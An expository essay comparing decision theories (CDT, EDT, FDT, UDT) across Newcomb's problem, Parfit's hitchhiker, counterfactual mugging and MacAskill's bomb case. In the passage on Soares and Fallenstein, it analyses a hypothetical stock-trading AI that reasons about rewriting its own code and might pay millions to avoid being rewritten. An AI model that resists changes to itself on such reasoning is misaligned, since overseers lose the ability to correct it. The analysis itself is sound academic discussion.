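To compare decision theories, people have to agree on what to score as well as which problems to count. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between several measures: how much FDT agents get, how much an agent would average if she faced the same problem repeatedly, and how she would do in possible worlds other than her own.

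The philosopher MacAskill borrows a distinction from ethics between a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right or wrong, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. In chess, checkmate is the criterion for winning, while rules of thumb such as not bringing the queen out too early are part of a procedure for playing well. Philosophers usually offer CDT and EDT as criteria for judging acts. If FDT is supposed to be the best procedure to follow, MacAskill says, it doesn't compete with them.

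Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes shows how much the choice of standard matters. Suppose the predictor, who is right 99% of the time, put $1 million in Box B if she expected you to leave the $1,000 behind when you saw the million. You can now see the million in the box.

If we score each act by its payoff, taking both boxes is better because it yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If Box B had been empty, taking both would have yielded $1,000 instead of nothing. By this standard, CDT and EDT agents always choose the better act, and a UDT agent who leaves the $1,000 behind wastes it.

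If we score the policy, we have to include the cases where you see that Box B is empty. The natural one-boxing policy is to take only Box B if it's full and both boxes if it's empty.

- One-boxing policy: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Always taking both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

If we score a disposition (a lasting tendency to choose in a certain way) by its effects, the score depends on when you acquire it. A disposition to one-box is worth a great deal if you acquire it before the forecast, but acquiring it afterwards can only lose you $1,000.

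If we score decision procedures or whole agents, we also have to consider how they do in other situations. Someone who can't do FDT's calculations but always leaves the $1,000 when she sees a million will do as well in the transparent Newcomb problem as an FDT agent, with less effort. Over a lifetime, she might do better or worse than the FDT agent for reasons unrelated to predictors.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask us to imagine learning which decision theory a beloved daughter follows. They say everyone should be glad if it is FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. MacAskill replies that it depends on the world she lives in. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope she followed EDT, and if people burned FDT agents at the stake, he would hope she followed any other theory. The stake example is enough to make his point, though the gene example isn't very convincing,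 since following EDT would only be good news about her genes and wouldn't protect her from cancer. He adds that the best procedure for a real person would be a collection of rough rules, because nobody has time to apply CDT, EDT or FDT to every decision.

He suggests judging everything separately by its causal effects. If other people can tell what sort of person you are, it may be best to become someone who cooperates, even though each act of cooperation is a mistake. On this view there is no paradox, because the person and the act have different effects.

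Schwarz gives another reason not to credit an agent's success to her decision theory. Twins who reason alike are under arrest. If both confess, they get five years each, and if both keep silent, they get one year each. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A CDT agent who cares only about her own sentence confesses, and so does her twin. But suppose each minds the other's sentence as much as her own. The total is two years if both keep silent and ten in every other case, so a CDT agent can't do worse by keeping silent. An engineer who wanted agents to do well in such situations could therefore build CDT agents who care about other people. Schwarz admits that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over their lifetimes by following FDT, but he doesn't think that makes FDT's recommendations right.

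He suggests testing instead which theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, regardless of how the agents got into them. Selfish CDT agents generally win by this test because it ignores their smaller chance of facing a full box. He admits that he can't prove it is the better test.

### Scoring by the prior

Abram Demski, who defends updateless decision theory (UDT), answered MacAskill that when he claims UDT agents get the most utility, he means that they follow the policy with the highest expected utility by their own prior. With the transparent boxes, that policy is one-boxing, worth $990,010 in expectation. By this standard, it doesn't matter that an agent who has seen the million could get another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

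MacAskill objects that we shouldn't judge choices by what we believed before we learned better. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but after trying both you prefer hummus. Avocado was the better choice by your prior, but you should obviously take the hummus.

This misses the difference between an act and a policy. Suppose you were 60% confident that you would prefer avocado to hummus, and that the sandwich you prefer is worth 10 and the other nothing. Always choosing avocado has an expected value of 6 by your prior, but choosing whichever you turn out to like has an expected value of 10. So a UDT agent that learns it prefers hummus takes the hummus, as Demski points out. For most decisions, the best policy by the prior is to use what you have learned in the ordinary way. The exceptions arise when someone rewards you for what you would do after a particular observation.

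Demski compares critics who dwell on the bad outcomes of such a policy to a gambler who accepts a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then decides that the bet was irrational. He thinks a properly stated decision problem should include how agents get into it, and that we should score agents on the whole problem, including that part. Then, he says, we no longer need a fairness condition. We can draw the problem as a tree of chance events and choices, with a payoff at the end of each path. Since the tree shows what players do and not which theory they follow, it can't represent a mind reader who pays agents for following EDT.

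This makes the claim precise, but also rather easy to establish. UDT is the theory that you should follow the best policy by your prior, so its followers come first when we rank people by that standard. A CDT supporter could instead rank people by whether their acts have the best expected effects, and CDT agents would come first. Demski needs some reason to prefer his standard to the CDT supporter's.

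### Greene's experiments

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, looks for a standard modeled on how scientists test medicines. To test whether a drug works, researchers vary the treatment, hold other causes fixed and see who recovers. Decision theorists can do the same in thought experiments, but they have to decide what to vary.

If we vary only the act and hold the contents of the boxes fixed, two-boxing pays $1,000 more, whether the boxes are opaque or transparent. If we instead vary the theory people follow, the predictor responds to the change, so people whose theory leads them to one-box tend to get $1 million. Greene concludes that a one-boxer can agree with CDT supporters that only causal effects matter, because the theory you follow has a causal effect on the prediction.

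He calls a theory "success-first" if it aims to do well in experiments that vary the theory. In the smoking lesion problem, neither your choice nor your theory affects whether you have the lesion, so smoking does better in both experiments. A success-first theory should therefore lead you to smoke, and to one-box whether the box is transparent or opaque. EDT isn't success-first, because an EDT agent who can see the million takes both boxes.

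Greene puts three conditions on the experiments:

- The agents' probabilities match the real chances.
- The agents can do any calculation they need.
- The rules for rewards and punishments don't refer to the agent's theory.

The last condition is his version of fairness. If a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, we learn no more about CDT than we would about a flu drug if someone poisoned all the patients who took it. Even with these conditions, Greene suspects that no theory does best in every experiment.

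Greene argues for comparing whole theories, even when we want to know which act is rational. False beliefs, bad luck and lack of ability can all stop people from getting what they want, and Greene thinks it would be odd if being rational did so too. That does sound odd, but causal theorists already accept that being rational can leave people worse off when someone else decides how rational and irrational people are rewarded. Greene recognises that they can consistently go on testing acts instead of theories.

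In Greene's approach, an experiment on theories starts when the agent could first adopt one, so your theory can't have influenced a forecast made before you were born. Greene says that if we counted success that depended on such a forecast, we would be testing whatever produces agents, not how rationally those agents decide. Prometheus makes his forecast from a blueprint, before the agent exists, so success in his problem wouldn't count in favour of a theory by Greene's standard.

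Finding a theory that passes Greene's tests is hard. David Gauthier proposed in the 1980s that you should carry out a plan if it was the best plan at some earlier time. But he didn't say which time, and the best plan changes from one-boxing to two-boxing once the forecast is made. Edward McClennen's "resolute" agents carry out plans they have actually made, so they two-box if they first hear of the predictor when she offers them the boxes.

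Christopher Meacham avoided this in 2010 by asking what you would have bound yourself to do before you had any evidence. Greene replies that without evidence you wouldn't know the date. Suppose a nearly perfect predictor makes her forecast at noon on 1 July 2017. Binding yourself to one-box gains you about $999,000 if the forecast is still to come, but loses you $1,000 if it has already happened. The expected gain therefore depends on your initial probability that it isn't noon yet.

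- Expected gain from binding yourself: p × $999,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000

This is positive only if p is above 0.1%. It's hard to see what p should be for someone who knows nothing, and it's strange that whether you should one-box today depends on p. Greene thinks FDT might solve the problem, since an FDT agent asks what her decision procedure outputs instead of where she is in time.

### Would the agent keep its theory?

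Demski also argues that his standard isn't just one among many. If agents could choose which theory to follow in later problems, CDT and EDT agents would switch to FDT for many of the problems that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, while FDT agents would keep their theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with a program that will publish an embarrassing secret and cost you $1,000,000 unless you pay her $1,000. She doesn't want the secret published, because it incriminates her too, so she runs the program only if she predicts that you will pay. Once it is running, CDT and EDT agents pay, which makes them good targets. Both would spend money beforehand to bind themselves to refuse, if they could.

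An FDT agent refuses to pay, so a perfect predictor leaves her alone. If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, she compares the cost of paying with the average cost of refusing. When the blackmailer wrongly expects 0.09% of refusers to pay, refusing costs an average of $900, so she still refuses. If the error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay, and she doesn't wish she followed CDT in either case.

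A theory that its own followers would abandon seems to have something wrong with it. But a CDT agent wouldn't convert to FDT completely. She has a reason to become a one-boxer only if the forecast hasn't been made yet, so she would choose a theory that resembles FDT for forecasts made after she switches and CDT for those made before.

A theory isn't good just because its followers want to keep it, either. Someone whose only rule is "always take the left-hand option, and never change this rule" would keep her rule forever. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT is stable in fair problems, as far as they know. An FDT agent who heard that people were burning FDT agents at the stake would switch theories as quickly as anyone. We therefore still need the fairness condition and the argument about what "depends" means.

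The remaining disagreement is whether the best procedure has to lead to the best acts. Demski thinks it does, while MacAskill thinks we can judge the two separately and shouldn't be surprised when the best procedure leads to acts that aren't the best.

### Bets that CDT agents lose

Oesterheld and Conitzer try to avoid these difficulties by looking for a case where a CDT agent loses money although she could have walked away. In Newcomb's problem, the two-boxer can say that she was never able to get more than $1,000. She can't make that excuse if she had the option of keeping all her money. A problem that pays people for following a rival theory doesn't have this feature, so the same objection doesn't automatically apply to every theory.

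In their example, Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each. You may buy one or neither. Yesterday, she put $3 in each box she predicted you wouldn't buy. You both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right, and you can't randomise your choice in a way she can't foresee.

Whichever box you buy, there is only a 25% chance that it contains money.

- Buying a box: 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

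An EDT agent buys nothing. A CDT agent, though, treats the prediction as already fixed. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be her probabilities that the seller predicted she would buy Box 1, Box 2 and neither box, respectively.

- Chance that Box 1 is full: p₀ + p₂
- Chance that Box 2 is full: p₀ + p₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two chances add up to 1 + p₀. At least one of them must therefore be 50% or more, and she calculates that buying that box will gain her at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average. She buys it and loses 25 cents on average.

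The seller doesn't need to predict especially well. If she is right only 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The CDT agent still values one of them at 5 cents or more above its price, but loses about 5 cents on average when it buys. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that most people play rock-paper-scissors predictably enough for a computer program to beat them. They also think these cases matter more in practice than Newcomb's problem, because a seller can make money by setting them up.

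A CDT supporter can reply that people who refuse to buy also miss out on money. Someone who reliably buys nothing has a 75% chance of facing two full boxes, and otherwise one of the boxes is full. If she picked one at random, and the seller hadn't foreseen this, it would contain $3 with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. She is therefore turning down an average profit of about $1.63, by causal reasoning. The buyer faces worse boxes and tries to do as well as she can with them. This is much the same reply as in Newcomb's problem, so Oesterheld and Conitzer haven't completely escaped the dispute about what to expect from an act you don't perform.

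The reply is harder to defend here, however, because a CDT agent can't settle on any choice without seeing a reason to change it. As soon as she knows which box she will buy, she thinks it is 75% likely to be empty and would rather have the other one. If she knows she will buy nothing, she would rather buy a box. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, a CDT agent who knows she will take both boxes still thinks she should.

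Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. A CDT agent knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose 25 cents by doing so, so it pays. It is then certain to lose 20 cents, although it could have kept all its money by turning down both offers.

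She might reply that people can reasonably see things differently at different times. Her view of one-boxing also changes once Newcomb's predictor has made the forecast, and most philosophers don't find that damning. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the forecast explains the change in Newcomb's problem, whereas nothing relevant happens between Monday and Tuesday. They also admit that an EDT agent would pay on Monday if she knew she would follow CDT on Tuesday, so the fault lies in Tuesday's purchase.

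This is stronger evidence against ordinary CDT than the fact that two-boxers end up poorer, because it doesn't require comparing people who had different opportunities. But it doesn't clearly favor EDT, since Wells's EDT agent paid $2,000 to avoid looking at a light, and Conitzer himself published a sure-loss argument against EDT in 2015.

The seller's offer also doesn't force anyone to one-box. Suppose a two-boxer considers several sets of probabilities and judges each act by the set that makes it look worst. Each of the seller's boxes is probably empty on one of those sets, so she buys neither. But taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is worth $1,000 more than taking one on every set, so she still two-boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention this rule as one way to repair CDT.

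| Standard | What it compares | Which theory it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Score per act | Results of the options open to you now | CDT or EDT, depending on how you calculate; both beat UDT if you can see the million |
| Score per policy | Average results by the prior | UDT |
| Score per agent type | What a theory's followers earn over their lives | Whichever theory their surroundings reward |
| Self-endorsement | Whether agents would keep their theory | FDT, in fair problems |
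| Resistance to sure loss | Whether agents pay to avoid their own later choices | EDT and FDT over ordinary CDT in Oesterheld and Conitzer's case, though EDT agents lose in others |

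## How does updateless decision theory choose, and what does it gain?

UDT comes first when we score policies by the prior, but we need to go through the calculation to see how much its followers gain and what they have to give up.

### The procedure

A UDT agent chooses in five steps.

1. She lists the ways the world might be and gives each one its prior probability.
2. She lists the policies she could follow.
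3. She works out how each world would turn out under each policy, including anything a predictor would do because of the policy.
4. For each policy, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by the prior probability of that world and adds up the results.
5. She takes the policy with the highest total. Whatever she then observes, she does what the policy assigns to that observation, without going back to revise the probabilities.

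As a formula, the value of a policy f is:

EU(f) = Σ P(w) × U(w, f)

Here P(w) is the prior probability of world w, U(w, f) is the utility of how w turns out if she follows f, and the sum runs over all the worlds. If f* is the policy with the highest value, she does f*(x) when she observes x.

The formula also shows why following the best policy usually comes to the same thing as updating, as it did with the sandwiches. Suppose that what you do after an observation matters only in worlds where you make that observation. The sum then splits into a separate part for each observation, and the part for x is:

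P(x) × Σ P(w given x) × U(w, act)

P(x) is the same for every act, so the best act is the one you would pick after updating on x in the ordinary way.

In Dai's example from *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an urn starts with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, an AI states the probability that the ball will be red, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the colour that comes out. The best policy is to say 1/2 before the first draw and 4/9 after a red ball, since four of the nine remaining balls are red. What the AI says after a red ball makes no difference in worlds where the first ball was white, so those worlds don't affect which answer is best, and the AI doesn't have to rule them out first.

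Predictors can break this separation, because what you would do after one observation then affects worlds where you observe something else.

### Choosing an act or choosing a whole policy

Dai's first version, now known as UDT1, treats possible worlds as computer programs that call the agent as a subroutine. The agent receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and compares the outputs it could return for X rather than comparing policies. For each output Y, a component Dai called the "mathematical intuition" estimates how all the programs would run if the agent returned Y on X.

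McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote out the formula:

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

E is a full history of how the programs run, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that this history occurs if the agent returns Y on X. This version is already updateless, because the sum includes programs in which the agent never receives X.

The agent can fail to coordinate with its copies because it chooses an action for one input at a time. Suppose two copies of you are in separate rooms, and a screen shows "1" to one copy and "2" to the other. Each presses button A or button B, and both win $10 if they press different buttons. The copy that sees "1" can't tell which button is better without knowing what the other copy will press. If both copies find the buttons equally good and break the tie alphabetically, they both press A and win nothing.

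Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would automatically produce the best overall strategy. In a passage reproduced in *UDT1.01: The Story So Far* (2024), he reports finding an apparent counterexample. His revised version of 2010, UDT1.1, therefore compares whole policies:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The example with the buttons has four policies, and two of them win: "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2". Both copies do the same calculation and break the tie the same way, so they choose the same policy and press different buttons. A UDT1 agent might also succeed if each copy's mathematical intuition happened to predict what the other would press, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

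The formula with P(w) and U(w, f) is a simple case of UDT1.1, in which the agent knows how each world would turn out under each policy. McAllister points out that a UDT1.1 agent can do the whole calculation before receiving any input, and then only has to look up its answer.

### Transparent boxes

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor fills Box B only if she expects you to take just that box when you see it full. A UDT agent compares four policies, including the natural one-boxing policy and always taking both boxes. If the predictor is right 99% of the time whatever the policy, the agent considers two worlds, one where she predicts correctly and one where she doesn't.

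| Policy | She is right (99%) | She is wrong (1%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only B if it's full, both if it's empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Always only B | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Always both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| Both if B is full, only B if it's empty | $0 | $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

A UDT agent picks the policy in the top row, so she leaves the $1,000 even when she sees the million. She believes what she sees, but the sum that favours this policy still includes the world where the box is empty.

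CDT and EDT agents take both boxes and average $11,000. The EDT agent no longer one-boxes because she can already see the million, so taking only Box B would give her no further evidence that it is there.

UDT's advice depends heavily on what the predictor responds to. Suppose she instead fills Box B if she expects you to take only Box B on seeing it *empty*. The best policy is then to take both boxes when Box B is full and only Box B when it's empty, which has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990. In the rare cases where the predictor errs, a UDT agent sees that Box B is empty but still takes only that box, leaving the $1,000 behind.

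### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a case that feels less contrived. Your car has broken down in the desert and you have no cash. A driver who is good at reading people will take you to town only if he expects you to pay him $1,000 once you get there. You care only about your survival and your money, and nobody will enforce the debt or find out if you don't pay.

For illustration, let's value your survival at $1,000,000 and suppose the driver is right 99% of the time.

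- Pay on reaching town: 0.99 × $999,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $989,010
- Don't pay: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000

A UDT agent pays when she gets to town, and would do so even if the driver's predictions were only slightly better than a coin toss. CDT and EDT agents keep the money, because they are already safe and would gain nothing by paying the $1,000. The driver usually predicts this, so he leaves nearly all of them in the desert.

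If the driver predicts perfectly, a supporter of UDT can add that nobody has ever reached town and then refused to pay. On this view, an agent at the cash machine who imagines not paying should imagine herself back in the desert. A causal decision theorist answers that nothing she does at the cash machine can put her back there.

Many people agree with UDT that the passenger should pay, though some of them are probably thinking of honour, which the example leaves out. UDT's answer is also easier to accept because she is paying for a ride she has already received.

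### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case without that consolation. Omega, a predictor you know to be honest, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. Omega will never visit you again.

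- Pay on tails: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- Refuse: $0

A UDT agent hands over the money and gets nothing for it. Nesov also rules out the possibility that another version of the agent got rich, by stipulating that the coin landed tails in practically all branches of reality. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, different outcomes of a quantum event can all occur in different branches.

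*Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) gives the updateless reasoning. Your decision affects what happens on both heads and tails, and the two have equal weight, so learning how the coin landed doesn't change which choice is best. With these prizes, paying is the better policy even if Omega is an imperfect predictor, as long as it is right more than 50.5% of the time.

CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay. The coin has already landed, so paying causes a $100 loss and isn't evidence of any better outcome. Yet, as LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes, both would see the value of agreeing to pay if someone asked them before the toss.

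In a symmetric version of the case, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives you $10,000 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. People who would pay on either side always gain $9,900, while people who would refuse on either side gain nothing. This avoids the awkwardness of paying for a prize that exists only in another possible world. But an EDT agent might pay too, because paying on tails is evidence that she would have paid on heads. So the symmetric version is closer to the original Newcomb's problem, and it gives little support to paying in Nesov's case.

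### Why agents who update would want to bind themselves

In all three cases, CDT and EDT agents do something that they would have paid to prevent.

| | What CDT and EDT agents do | Their average | UDT agents' average | Most they would pay to bind themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes | Take both on seeing the million | $11,000 | $990,010 | $979,010 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Keep the $1,000 in town | $10,000 | $989,010 | $979,010 |
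| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse on tails | $0 | $4,950 | $4,950 |

You could do this, as Nesov suggests, by signing a contract with a third party before the toss. The contract costs you $1,000 if you refuse Omega. If the coin then lands tails, you lose $100 by paying or $1,000 by refusing, so under any of these theories you should pay.

Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* calls a plan "choosable" if you could rationally settle on it in advance, sure that you would follow it, and "implementable" if you could rationally do what it says at each step. For a CDT agent who hears about Omega before the toss, "pay on tails" is choosable but not implementable. For a UDT agent it is both, so she doesn't need the contract. A post called *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes such choices as cooperating with your past self, and suggests that people will find the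 recommendations less absurd that way.

Binding yourself works only if you get the chance in time. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a stock-trading AI and a researcher who can predict its behavior perfectly from its source code. The researcher has a virus that, once released, will cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the AI will pay. As with the blackmailer who threatened to publish a secret, a CDT agent pays once the virus is out, but would rewrite itself to refuse if it could do so before the researcher read its code.

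But suppose the researcher copies the AI's original code before the AI has a chance to rewrite itself. A CDT agent then sees no benefit in rewriting itself, because it can't influence what the researcher's copy does. If it is sure the copy would stay as it is, it expects to be blackmailed anyway, and being unable to pay would turn a $100 million loss into a $150 million one. It might pay as much as $49 million to avoid being rewritten. A UDT agent reasons that whatever it decides, the copy decides too. So it refuses to pay, and the researcher never releases the virus.

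Soares and Fallenstein use the example to separate two ideas in UDT: choosing policies instead of acts, and supposing that your procedure gives a different output everywhere it runs. UDT needs both, because a CDT agent that chose policies would refuse ordinary blackmail but still pay the researcher who took its code early.

They also argue that choosing policies can't make an agent worse off, because "respond to each observation as an updating agent would" is itself one of the policies. This is right if we judge policies by the prior, but UDT agents can still do worse than their opponents. In a game they take from Vladimir Slepnev, a human and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. Each gets their number in dollars if the total is 10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. The human knows that the UDT agent can simulate her perfectly, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this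 and writes 1, which is the best it can do, so it ends up with $1 to her $9 because it can predict her.

### Where does the prior come from?

The $4,950 depends on giving heads a probability of one half, although you know the coin landed tails by the time you calculate it. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where that half comes from. The natural candidate is your probability before Omega told you the result, but you had many different probabilities at different times, and you may never have thought about Omega at all.

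Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined No-mega, who gives you $10,000 if you would refuse to pay Omega and nothing if you would pay. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise.

- Policy of paying Omega: (1 − p) × $4,950
- Policy of refusing: p × $10,000

Paying is the better policy only if p is below about 33%. If p is 40%, a UDT agent refuses, even after she opens the box and finds Omega inside. An agent who updated on finding Omega, but not on how the coin landed, would pay.

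One commenter replied that, outside such a set-up, you should expect people who reward refusing to be about as common as people who reward paying, so the two roughly cancel out. That may be true, but it's a claim about what the prior should be, and UDT doesn't supply one. In Dai's version, the programmer must specify which worlds the agent cares about and how much weight each gets. He suggests including every possible mathematical structure by default, in case all of them exist. The weights would then look more like preferences than beliefs about which world is real.

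Updateless decision theory is harder to apply when the uncertainty is about mathematics. Suppose Omega looks up the billionth digit of pi instead of tossing a coin, and asks you for $100 if the digit is odd. Before doing any calculation, you would think odd and even equally likely, and paying would look as good as it did with the coin. But a prior that included all of arithmetic would give the true digit a probability of 1, and paying would then be a pure loss. The formula doesn't specify how much arithmetic the agent should know before it stops updating, and the same problem arises for a repair that lets the agent update on some facts but not others.

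### Which processes run your procedure?

A UDT agent also has to know which parts of the world would change if her procedure gave a different output. This is easy if the predictor runs an exact copy of her, but Soares and Fallenstein admit that it gets difficult quickly. The predictor's program might be written in another language, or someone might have scrambled it deliberately. Some processes only partly follow her procedure, such as an opponent who does the same as her 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise.

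MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means "negative" there too, the two calculators run different algorithms. If it means "positive" there, they run the same algorithm and write the answers differently, even though the foreign machine is physically the same in both cases. He adds that some large and irrelevant process, such as part of the US economy, might happen to have the same structure as the agent's decision procedure. She would then have to suppose that this process changed too whenever she imagined her procedure giving a different output.

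*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum essay by a writer who thinks CDT is probably correct, adds a case with two predictors. One box always holds $1,000, and Box B holds $3,000 if the predictor expects you to one-box. One predictor checks for a gene that 99.9% of two-boxers have, while the other runs a simulation of you that is 99.9% accurate. They make the same mistakes, so their forecasts always agree. An FDT agent should two-box if the gene test determines what is in Box B and one-box if the simulation does. The essay argues that this is absurd, since the contents of Box B are the same either way.

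This is less damaging than it looks. A supporter of FDT can reply that the forecasts agree about everyone who actually plays, but that if a player's procedure gave a different output, the simulation would change and the gene wouldn't. She treats the smoking lesion problem the same way. Her reply depends on there being a fact about what would have changed.

### Supposing that a fixed procedure gave another output

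UDT shares FDT's difficulty with logical impossibilities. If an agent's procedure in fact outputs "pay", she may be supposing something impossible when she works out what would happen if it output "refuse".

Soares and Fallenstein describe an attempt to handle this with formal proofs. For each possible outcome, from best to worst, the agent looks for a proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic that one of its policies leads to that outcome. It adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof. In the case of the researcher who took the code early, the best outcome is losing nothing. The agent can prove that if its procedure outputs "refuse", the researcher's copy does too and no blackmail occurs, so it refuses.

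This goes wrong if we use it to advise a program whose options are "low", "medium" and "high", where higher is better, but which always outputs "low". We can prove that the program doesn't output "medium". In standard logic, a false statement implies everything, so we can also prove that if it outputs "medium", it gets the best possible outcome. The search may then recommend "medium", although "high" is better.

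The method avoids this trap when the agent reasons about itself. If there were a proof in arithmetic that the agent doesn't choose some policy, there would also be a proof that the policy leads to the best outcome. The agent would then choose that policy, contradicting the first proof. So the first proof can't exist, as long as arithmetic is consistent. But the method can't deal with chance, and it needs a computer that can always tell whether a proof exists, which is impossible. Soares and Fallenstein say that nobody has a satisfactory theory.

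Schwarz thinks the difficulty is more fundamental and makes three complaints about FDT that apply equally to UDT when its agents suppose such impossible outputs.

- When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, Box B would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.
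- An agent who stays certain of basic arithmetic while supposing that a function gave a different output no longer has coherent probabilities, because basic arithmetic rules the supposition out.
- It isn't clear what to hold fixed. If the procedure gave a different answer in this problem, would it still give the same answers in others? If not, the agent might choose an act here because of its benefits somewhere else.

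He wonders why FDT agents don't suppose something possible instead, such as "I am the kind of agent who one-boxes in this problem". That supposition would work well when the predictor examines the agent herself. But a twin who merely reasons as she does wouldn't obviously change with her, and defenders of FDT and UDT want agents to cooperate with such twins.

*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* goes further, concluding that FDT makes no recommendations at all. Newcomb's predictor presumably uses a program that resembles yours but isn't identical to it. In the impossible world where your program gives a different output, there is no fact about what the predictor's program would do. The essay considers an obvious repair, which is to ask how much money you would expect to have if you learned that your procedure one-boxes. But this turns FDT into an updateless version of EDT, whose followers would one-box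 even if the predictor only checked a gene, and would give up smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

Defenders reply that CDT needs impossible suppositions too. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent imagines her act changing while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz denies this, and the 2026 essay repeats his answer. He says that when a CDT agent imagines one-boxing, she imagines her decision function producing that choice, and holds fixed only what her act doesn't cause. Even if she is a computer program, she can suppose that her hardware did something different, which is unlikely but possible, so CDT has the easier task in this respect.

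Defenders also regard the problem as a technical one that somebody may yet solve, but the essay rejects this reply because every recommendation FDT makes depends on the missing piece. The essay is right that the gap isn't minor, but wrong that it leaves FDT unable to recommend anything. If Omega runs an exact copy of you, it is fairly clear that, if you pay, you should expect it to predict that you will. And when a problem states how the forecast varies with the policy, as the one with transparent boxes does, anyone can fill in the table without supposing anything impossible. The case of the driver in the desert is harder because he judges you by your face and voice, and nobody can yet say whether his forecast follows from your decision procedure or is merely correlated with it. If it is merely correlated, an FDT agent has no reason to pay him.

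## Is it a failure to take the worse of two options you can see?

A UDT agent who can see a million dollars in Box B still leaves the $1,000 behind. Many people accept this because she gets the million. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case with a similar structure in which she burns to death.

### The bomb

You face two open boxes, Left and Right, and you must take one. Left holds a live bomb, and if you take it you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

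A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to see which of two boxes, Left or Right, you would take. If the simulation took Right, she put a bomb in Left. If it took Left, she left that box empty. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left you a note saying that she predicted Right, so there is a bomb in Left. You have a happy life, but you are the last person in the universe, so you have no reputation to protect, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

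An FDT agent reasons that if her procedure output "Left", the simulation would have output it too, and there would be no bomb. A UDT agent compares policies for responding to such a note. Suppose losing D dollars would be as bad for her as burning to death.

- Average cost of taking Left: D × 10⁻²⁴
- Average cost of taking Right: about $100

Left is the better policy unless D is more than 10²⁶ dollars, roughly a trillion times what the world economy produces in a year. If she would give up $10 billion to avoid burning to death, the policy of taking Left costs her a hundred-trillionth of a dollar on average.

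Someone who updates on what she has read does a simpler sum.

- Cost of taking Left: D
- Cost of taking Right: $100

CDT and EDT agents therefore take Right, and they don't need to trust the note much to do so. If D is $10 billion, Right is better for anyone who thinks there is more than a one in 100 million chance that the bomb is real.

### What the updateless verdict depends on

MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation saw, and several commenters noticed that this matters. One, replying to a LessWrong copy of a later essay about the case, asked why a supporter of FDT wouldn't take Left unless she saw evidence of a bomb. Whether that policy works depends on what the predictor showed the simulation.

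| Policy | Average cost if the simulation saw an empty Left box | Average cost if the simulation saw the bomb and the note |
|---|---|---|
| Always take Left | D × 10⁻²⁴ | D × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Take Left unless you see a bomb | $100 × 10⁻²⁴ | About $100 |

In the first column, a UDT agent who sees a bomb takes Right like everyone else. The objection therefore applies only in the second column, where the predictor tested what you would do in exactly this situation.

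It also depends on the agent having almost no doubt about the predictor. Suppose there is a small chance, d, that the predictor was just tossing a coin. An agent who always takes Left then has an extra d/2 chance of burning to death. If D is $10 billion, this extra risk costs more than $100 on average once d is above one in 50 million, so a UDT agent takes Right. One commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a 2021 reply to MacAskill on LessWrong, said that no evidence would convince him of an error rate of one in 10²⁴, and that in practice he would take Right.

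Other people object to the stakes. A commenter on MacAskill's piece imagines a button that gives you $100 but has a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning you to death. He expects most people to refuse, which would show that tiny chances of horrible outcomes confuse us whatever decision theory we hold. He suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine.

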